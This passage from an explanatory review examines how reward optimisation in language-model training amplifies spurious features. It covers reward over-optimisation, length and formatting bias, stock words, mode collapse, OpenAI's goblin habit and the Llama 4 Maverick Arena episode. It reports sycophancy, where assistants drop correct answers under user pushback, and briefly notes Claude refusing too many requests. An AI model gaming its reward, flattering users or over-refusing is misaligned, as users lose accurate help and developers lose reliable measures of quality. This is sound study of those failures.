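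Under strong optimisation, the highest rewards dominate the average weights and can reverse the direction in which a feature's frequency changes. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a simple construction, which we can illustrate with our own numbers. Suppose 30% of responses initially contain a list, and all of these score 1. Of the responses without a list, 95% score 0 and 5% score 3, so their mean is 0.15. Lists have the higher mean reward, and with $\beta = 1$ their share rises to 37%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 strengthens the optimisation, and their share falls to 13% because the few responses that score 3 now hold most of the weight. The same reversal occurs with best-of-N, where lists appear in 67% of the responses selected by best-of-4 but 3% of those selected by best-of-100. A developer who checks a feature under mild optimisation therefore can't assume that it will move the same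 way under stronger optimisation.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors in the reward, where very large errors are extremely rare, from heavy-tailed ones, where they are more common. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high reward despite the KL penalty while being no more useful than the base policy. The penalty is weak here because it grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely a response becomes. Moving 0.1% of the probability onto a response that the base policy gives once in a trillion times adds about 0.02 to the KL divergence. If the reward model mistakenly scored that response at a million, the average reward would rise by 1,000, even though 99.9% of responses would be the same as before.

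With light-tailed errors, by contrast, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy become more and more useful. The reward models Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, so their result is mainly a warning about other sources of reward, since heavy tails are common in real-world quantities.

### Assumptions, and a test in real training

The covariance formula describes an idealised optimum. It assumes a fixed reward, a finite average weight and training that reaches the exact solution. It also assumes that training can set the distribution of responses for each prompt separately. A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit of writing lists learned from recipes can spread to condolence letters. Real training also stops before the optimum and learns only from the responses it samples. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a feature's change more reliably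 than its size. The best-of-N version doesn't need these assumptions because it describes the sampling itself. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps predicted whether best-of-N made sycophancy more or less common.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small policies, one from the Qwen family of models and one from the Llama family, against a reward model from each family. Both reward models had learned from the same preference data and were about equally accurate, but neither checked facts. On questions about studies, towns and companies that don't exist, the Qwen reward model scored invented details above admissions of uncertainty. Before this training, the policies invented details in 83% and 95% of these tests. Training against the Qwen reward model raised the figures to 97% and 100%.

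The Llama reward model favoured displays of diligence. Policies trained against it often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. They left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% and 21% before training, and invented details much less often. Neither reward model clearly distinguished responses that followed a user's wrong suggestion from those that didn't. The policies' tendency to follow such suggestions changed by no more than 9 points, which is consistent with a covariance near zero.

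By the end of reinforcement learning with the Qwen policy and Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the reward that true quality didn't justify, but it accounted for none under best-of-N, even with 256 samples. This difference also fits the idea that selection stays closer to the base policy. The experiments used policies with only 1 to 2 billion parameters and measured true quality with larger reward models, so the percentages may not apply to commercial chatbots.

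### When quality falls as the reward rises

$g$ can also measure a response's quality. If better responses tend to get higher rewards, mild optimisation pressure improves the policy. Under strong pressure, the result depends on the responses with the highest rewards, which may be bad. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. The base policy produces two of them 49% of the time each, with acceptability 0.9 and 0.6, and the third 2% of the time, with acceptability 0.4. A spurious feature gives the third response the highest reward, but it is so rare that reward and acceptability still correlate positively across base responses. Average acceptability starts at 0.74 and rises at first, then falls towards 0.4 as the policy concentrates on the third response.

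Researchers call this pattern *reward over-optimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised policies against them. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the gain in gold score followed

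$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

with different fitted constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. The best-of-N formula, which they chose using results up to N = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels made the decline less severe. The KL penalty acted much like stopping training early, though the researchers caution that this could depend on their settings.

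Gao and colleagues show that simple noise can't explain the decline. If the learned reward equals quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, then half of any gain in reward is a gain in quality, so quality keeps rising. Quality falls only if something the reward model learned stops being true. For instance, longer answers may be better at every length in the training data but not beyond it. The reward model still scores longer answers higher, so optimisation takes the policy to lengths that no annotator judged. DPO and similar methods have the same problem, even though they don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same type of curve fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

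In recent experiments, quality either declined or levelled off as optimisation continued. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions with rubric scores as the reward and tested it on a different set of health questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. In the experiments of Wang, Du and colleagues, quality levelled off instead, and between 41% and 66% of the final gain in learned reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, but their direct evidence is thin, with only one exploratory run using a looser penalty.

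*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward doesn't always affect quality in the same way under optimisation. Adding the same error to every score, for instance, does no harm. The paper also summarises earlier results on inference-time selection, in which quality can improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The covariance formula allows all three because the covariance between quality and the weights can change sign as optimisation pressure changes.

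Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. For $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, they find that the true gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}.$$

The logarithm comes from treating training as a search for the best response. The theory assumes that the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses. The gap between the best of $2M$ draws and the average grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$, so going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by about 22%. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, raising it further brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, although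 a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels.

### How repeated rounds compound the effect

Developers sometimes train a policy, treat the result as the new base policy and train again. If the reward stays the same, each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. After $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

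so $k$ rounds with weight $\beta$ have the same effect as one round with weight $\beta/k$. In the list example with $\beta = 1$, the share goes from 30% to 54%, then 76%, then 90%. The KL penalty doesn't stop this because each round measures the distance from the latest policy, not from the original one. Training on the winners of best-of-4 compounds faster, from 30% to 76% to 99.7%, since two rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-16.

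Something similar can happen without planned rounds, when the outputs people like and keep enter later training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated retraining on outputs selected by a reward maximises the expected reward. This optimises human preferences only as far as the reward represents them, and if the reward included a bonus for lists, the process would optimise for that too. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add that people's tastes shift towards what they see. In their model, training only on selected outputs ends with a single output dominating, and an early advantage can determine which one.

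Both papers find that data from outside the loop can stabilise it. Wei and colleagues prove that with a large enough share of this reference data, the loop reaches the same outcome from any starting point. In the list example, if half the training data in each round comes from the base policy and half from the latest optimised policy, the share of lists settles at about 53% instead of approaching 100%.

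New labels can also slow the compounding, because annotators judge the responses that the changed policy writes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a gold reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the learned reward models improved, but the benefit levelled off after about three rounds. Restarting each round from the original base policy was the most robust approach, but it limited how far the policy could improve. In the list example, a restart would return the share to 30% before each round. If annotators themselves prefer lists, however, reward models trained on their new labels will keep giving lists a bonus.

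## Why trained models write long, formatted and mannered answers

Readers now expect chatbots to write long answers with lists, bold type, a cheerful tone and stock words such as "delve". *Over-stylised output* has more of these features than the task needs. Annotators may have wanted the feature, the reward model may have scored it too highly, or optimisation may have amplified it too much. The mix of causes differs from feature to feature.

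### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF came from longer answers in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters using PPO and three sets of labels. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to general questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange. RLCD is synthetic, and a language model wrote both answers in each pair, one from a prompt for a good reply and the other from a prompt for a bad one.

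Longer answers may deserve a higher reward, so the researchers compared answers of similar length. They sorted the outputs from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and calculated

$$\text{gain at equal length} = \sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_{\text{after},\,b} - \bar r_{\text{before},\,b}\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in bin $b$ and $w_b$ is the bin's share of all the outputs.

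| Labels | Average tokens, before and after | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% figure is based on few comparable answers, because the WebGPT policy's outputs barely overlapped in length with those from before training. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer, and the share rose to 15%. The Stack answers were already near the maximum length, so there was less to gain from writing more.

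Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that knows nothing about content. It gives the highest reward to answers of a target length $L$:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

AI judges designed to imitate human annotators preferred the resulting policy's answers to the starting policy's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

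Training a policy on length alone must have changed more than the length of its answers, because word count doesn't fully explain the judges' choices. On WebGPT, this policy averaged only 118 tokens, about half the length of the ordinary PPO policy's answers. Picking the longest of eight samples from the starting policy gave longer answers, averaging 141 tokens, but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the length-trained policy reached its target by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, its win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

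The labels only mildly favoured length. The longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Yet when reward models trained on these labels scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. On most training pairs, the models continued to give the two answers nearly even odds. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs they predicted correctly with high confidence, and the shorter answer had won in most of the pairs they got wrong with high confidence. Their reliance on length may therefore come from a small set of easy examples. Balancing the RLCD labels by length lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62, so an excess of longer winners can't be the whole cause.

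In the later experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people usually rejected the longer of two rewrites, while reward models usually preferred it. People seem to want the content that often makes an answer long, and reward models don't fully distinguish that content from length itself. Singhal and colleagues measured their percentages on small models and early datasets, so we can't use them to estimate how much of a current chatbot's reward comes from length.

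### Bold type, lists, links and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) traced the effect of formatting from preference labels to a trained policy. They first counted how often chosen and rejected responses contained each feature in about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes and several other datasets. They then generated responses containing a feature, removed it, and had preference models compare the two versions, with 200 pairs per feature. The table compares the human votes with the judgments of GPT-4 Turbo and FsfairX, a Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters. The last two columns count a tie as half a win.

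| Feature | Share of chosen and rejected responses with it (human votes) | GPT-4 Turbo picks the version with it | FsfairX picks the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 7.6% and 4.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 38.8% and 31.7% | 75.8% | 68.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% and 15.8% | 80.5% | 28.5% |
| Links | 1.2% and 1.1% | 87.3% | 64.5% |
| Emojis | 0.7% and 0.6% | 86.8% | 15.0% |

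The human column is on a different scale from the others. Voters compared different answers by different models, whereas the preference models compared nearly identical texts, where even a slight preference can decide almost every pair. We can still compare the direction of the preferences. GPT-4 Turbo favoured every feature, including links and emojis, for which the human votes were almost even.

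The reward model FsfairX gave lower scores to responses with exclamation marks and emojis, and higher scores to those with bold type. These preferences match its training data of 700,000 pairs, in which chosen responses made up 58% of the responses with bold type but only 45% of those with emojis.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues expect an unbiased reward model to prefer the formatted answer 50% of the time. That seems too strict for lists and links, since a recipe is harder to follow without numbered steps and removing a link can remove information. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people favoured structured answers about as often as reward models did. We lack a comparable test with people for bold type. It is more common among chosen answers in the Arena, but that may only reflect which models use it.

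AI judges may not assess substance reliably either. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji found that some deliberately flawed answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that AI judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

To test how much biased data it takes to bias a reward model, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every example containing the feature they were testing, such as a list or bold type. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen response had the feature and the rejected one was the same response without it. With no added pairs, the reward model picked the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% at 0.7%. For bold type, the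 three rates were 57.5%, 61% and 88%. The dataset had about 70,000 pairs before the deletions, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

This experiment makes a bias unusually easy to learn. The added pairs differ only in formatting, so the reward model can lower its loss on them only by using formatting, and no other examples contradict a preference for it. Ordinary data contain thousands of lists in rejected answers, which count against that preference. The result is therefore better evidence of what a faulty batch of labels could do than of how ordinary datasets produce the preference.

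Finally, the researchers used each reward model to score responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already used many lists and much bold type, and then trained Llama on those scored responses with DPO. Every resulting policy used more lists and bold type than the original model, even when all formatted examples had been removed from the reward model's training data.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also compared ways of optimising, using a starting policy with lighter formatting and a reward model biased towards both features. PPO and repeated rounds of DPO increased formatting more than a single round of DPO on the same total number of prompts. One round on 60,000 prompts had about the same effect as one round on 20,000, but further rounds added more formatting, as we would expect from the compounding described above. They think policies exploit formatting readily because changing the format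 is easier than improving the content. Wang and colleagues make the same argument about surface features in general.

### Separating formatting from content in a ranking

A model could also climb Chatbot Arena's public ranking by formatting its answers attractively. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced *style control*, which estimates how models would rank if their answers had the same length and amount of formatting.

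The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength $\theta$ and assumes that model A beats model B with probability $\sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B)$. Style control adds a term for each style feature:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}.$$

Here $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in A's answer, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. The features are the numbers of tokens, headings, bold passages and lists. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A difference of 20 tokens becomes 0.33 if the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 if they have 500 and 520.

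The regression can separate a model's strength from its style because the length of the model's answers varies between contests. If the model wins more often when its answer is the longer one, the regression attributes the difference to length. If each model always wrote in its own fixed style, it would be hard to tell from the votes whether a model won because of its strength or its style.

In the LMSYS regression, length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If LMSYS scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, as its wording suggests, a lead of one standard deviation in length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, and the same lead in lists raises it to 51%. When the regression left out length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so that coefficient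 included some of the effect of length.

The adjustment changed some models' ranks considerably. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On a subset of difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* had already described GPT-4o mini's distinctive use of lists and line breaks. It also noted that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Style control doesn't adjust for refusals.

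Style control can also deny a model credit it deserves. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes an answer both longer and better. Style control then attributes part of the improvement to length. The method corrects the ranking but doesn't change the votes, so a developer who trains on them still needs another way to deal with voters' preference for style.

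In April 2025 the Arena extended the method to emojis and tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify each model's tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That figure doesn't control for length or the model's strength, but a positive tone still had a small advantage in the full regression. The coefficient for emojis was almost zero (−0.004), so they may accompany a popular style without making it more popular.

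Voters usually preferred positive answers, but they also chose very negative answers over neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. A reward model that learned only to favor positive answers would do badly on such requests.

### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

Also in April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Its announcement, quoted in a reader's comment on the newsletter thezvi, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta had released.

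The Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the variant's contests. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also changed its rules for developers, which, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, had not specifically forbidden customised versions. Meta told reporters that it often experimented with variants and, as AiNews reports, that it had optimised this one for "conversationality".

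The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the Llama 4 variant's answers in the published contests as consistently longer and more formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. When Chen and colleagues controlled for style and sentiment, the variant's rank dropped. The Arena then tested the released model, which did worse than older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put the released model in 32nd place.

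The episode shows that a model tuned for conversation could win votes that the released model could not. It doesn't show how much of the gap came from style, because Meta stated the goal of the tuning but didn't describe the training, and the two versions may have differed in other ways. The votes also don't establish whether people wanted such answers. An Arena visitor usually judges one exchange, and a style that wins a single comparison may become tiresome in daily use.

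### Stock words

The use of words such as "delve" and "intricate" in scientific writing rose sharply after chatbots appeared. To look for the source, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared a small Llama model before and after preference training. Each version continued the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The trained version used the verb "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base version. Of the 814 words that the trained version used significantly more often than the base version did, all but one were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

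The largest increases are less reliable than they look. "Nuanced" rose by more than 8,000%, but the base model had used it only once or twice in 2.3 million words. The trained model had gone through instruction tuning and safety training as well as preference training. Juzek and Ward say that the first two are not known to cause overuse of words, so preference training is the most plausible cause but not the only possible one.

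They therefore tested whether people prefer such words. For each of 30 sets of keywords, they paired a generated abstract containing many of the overused words with one containing few. The two abstracts were about equally long, and neither contained notorious words such as "delve" that participants might recognise. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire annotators, and discarded nearly half the ratings in quality checks. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

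This difference from 50% is significant in a simple test that treats every rating as independent. But the ratings aren't independent, because each participant rated many pairs and each pair received many ratings. Juzek and Ward also report a regression that allows for this and call its result significant, but it tests whether 52.4% differs from zero, not from 50%. Its standard error works out at about 1.6 points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which isn't enough to rule out chance.

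If the preference is real, optimisation could still amplify it. A 52.4% share corresponds to a difference of $\ln(52.4/47.6) = 0.096$ in fitted reward. Optimisation multiplies the odds of the wordier version by 2.6 with $\beta = 0.1$, and by about 120 with $\beta = 0.02$. This calculation applies to a whole cluster of words in an abstract, so it doesn't predict how often a policy will use any one of them.

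In pairs where one version contained "nuanced", participants chose that version 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the wordier version in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that the word stood out and put people off. Annotators who skim unfamiliar text might take scholarly words as a sign of quality until they recognise them as a mannerism. Other possible explanations are the annotators' age or dialect, but earlier work had not confirmed the popular theory that "delve" comes from African varieties of English.

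### Sameness and the preference for the familiar

A trained model asked five times for a joke about coffee may give the same joke each time. This narrowing of output is called *mode collapse*. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of it to *typicality bias*, annotators' tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text. The paper cites psychological research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure and find easily processed statements more believable.

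They represent the bias by adding a term to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. Text that the base policy is likely to produce serves as the measure of typical text. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

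If several answers are equally good, the exponential is the same for all of them and only the power $\gamma$ matters. Any value above 1 shifts probability toward the answers that were already common. A creative request has many equally good answers, so a slight preference for familiar ones can determine which the model gives.

To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. Responses to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to have higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another (±0.07 for both). But equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a clear answer may be both more predictable and more helpful. Some of the estimated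 bias may therefore be a reasonable preference.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. If the base policy tells four equally good jokes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, then with $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is 6.7 and the most common joke's share rises to 87%. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For jokes of 20 tokens, we would have to divide $\alpha$ by 20. $\gamma$ would then be about 1.3, and the most common joke's share would rise only to 44%. The evidence for a preference for typical text is stronger than the evidence that this preference causes most of the collapse.

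Optimisation can narrow a model's output even without typicality bias. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that a policy trained without a KL penalty can maximise its reward by always giving the same top-scoring answer. Training data also affect diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 models, whose developers published versions from every stage of training, and found that two lines of models trained with the same sequence of methods but different data lost different amounts of diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that training on example answers can leave a model's output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

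Some repetition in model writing comes from copying the training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced the recurring combination of the name Elias and a lighthouse in AI-written fiction to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A reader who saw only the output might have attributed the combination to annotators' taste.

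As a remedy, Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask the model for several answers and the probability of each. When they asked directly for a US state, the model named California 95% of the time. With the new prompt, the probabilities it gave came close to how often each state's name appeared in a large collection of web text. In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, so the trained model had kept much of its variety.

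But the success of such prompts doesn't confirm that typicality bias caused the narrowing, since they could work whatever the cause. Asking for probabilities may not be necessary either. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on simple questions with many answers, requesting up to 100. With GPT-4o, a plain request for all the answers covered 92.8% of them, compared with 77.6% for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

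### The goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented mannerism in a commercial chatbot is the habit OpenAI's models developed of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a particular personality. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The model's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%.

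The numbers still looked harmless, and the company didn't find the source until after a larger increase with GPT-5.4. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy", which the company had instructed to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore had nearly 80 times as many mentions as any other response.

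The instructions explained only part of this, so OpenAI examined the training. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other responses to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score responses with these words higher. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were, but even a small difference could have a large effect under strong optimisation.

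Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common with those instructions, they also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. The covariance formula in the previous section leaves out this kind of spread between prompts.

Training on the model's own outputs probably reinforced the habit. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote responses containing creature words, and some of its responses were later used for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. OpenAI found many examples containing creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

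OpenAI doesn't say how it built the Nerdy reward or whether it used human comparisons, so the case doesn't show that human annotators liked goblins. An AI judge applying a description of the personality could have produced the same preference. Creature metaphors suit a personality that is supposed to be whimsical, but they became a spurious feature when they appeared in answers to people who hadn't asked for whimsy.

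The evidence for the reward's role is fairly strong, since OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks and tracked the habit during training. The role of the fine-tuning data is less certain, because OpenAI found the words in that data but does not report training otherwise identical models with and without those examples.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

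## Why trained models agree with and flatter users

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or validating a user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. It is harder to recognize than an irrelevant mention of a goblin in an answer about tax, because agreement is often the right response, for instance when a user says that the Earth orbits the Sun.

The usual explanation for why models agree with and flatter users is that annotators reward it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. The assistants reviewed an argument, poem or maths solution more favourably if the user claimed to like it, and less favourably if the user claimed not to. When a user replied "I don't think that's right.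 Are you sure?", they sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error in their analysis, although they could name the right poet when asked.

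### What annotators' choices reward

To find out whether human choices encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy, assertiveness and whether the response matches the user's beliefs. They then fitted

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{23} \alpha_j \phi_j\Big),$$

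where $\phi_j$ is 1 if the first response has more of feature $j$, −1 if the second has more, and 0 if they don't differ. The fit pulls each weight $\alpha_j$ towards zero unless the data support a larger value. It predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters that had learned from the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features of whether a response was preferred, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, so the labels reward both. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

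Some of the apparent preference for agreement may be a preference for correct answers, because the regression doesn't include whether the user's belief was correct. It does include truthfulness, so in principle it should compare equally truthful responses, but GPT-4 can't judge truthfulness perfectly. Users are often right, so agreement with their beliefs can be a proxy for accuracy that GPT-4 missed, as length was for quality in the earlier example.

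Sharma and colleagues also optimised responses against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. When they gave the same reward model a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for the truth, best-of-N selected more truthful answers, so the reward model could favour truth more than it did by default. In another test, people and reward models usually, but not reliably, preferred a response that corrected the user's mistake over a well-written one that confirmed it.

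### Which comparisons tilt the reward

Shapira and colleagues worked out what annotators' choices must look like for a reward model to favour sycophancy. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $y_1$ be a response from the base policy that agrees with the belief and $y_0$ one that corrects it. The *reward tilt* is the difference between their mean rewards:

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\big[r(x,y_1)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[r(x,y_0)\big].$$

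By the covariance formula, a positive tilt means that light optimisation makes agreement more common on that prompt.

Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, show only which answer is better within its group. Information about the gap between the groups has to come from mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind. If annotators' choices follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly, the difference in reward between any two responses equals the log-odds that annotators choose the first. Averaging over mixed pairs gives

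$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right].$$

Shapira and colleagues call the right-hand side the mixed-pair bias. It can be negative even if agreement wins most of the comparisons. Imagine that 90% of the agreeing answers are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed comparisons, but the average log-odds are

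$$0.9 \ln\frac{60}{40} + 0.1 \ln\frac{1}{99} \approx -0.09,$$

so the reward tilts slightly against it. The rare heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when agreement wins nearly every comparison.

Even with a negative tilt, strong optimisation can increase agreement. If the base policy in this example agrees half the time, optimising with $\beta = 0.1$ raises that share to 98%. The policy stops giving the fawning answers and keeps the mild ones, which score higher than any correction.

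Real choices rarely fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a second theorem allows for error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error in the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and let all the true and fitted probabilities for those pairs lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Writing $B(x)$ for the mixed-pair bias,

$$\Delta(x) \ge B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and an average error of 2 percentage points, the theorem guarantees a positive tilt only if $B(x)$ exceeds 0.22. Agreement would reach that level if the agreeing response won about 56% of the time in every mixed pair. Below the threshold, the tilt can be positive or negative. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the bias is 0.32 but the fitted reward has a tilt of −0.07. This can happen because the reward is also fitted to comparisons within each group, which can pull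 the scores away from the values that suit the mixed pairs.

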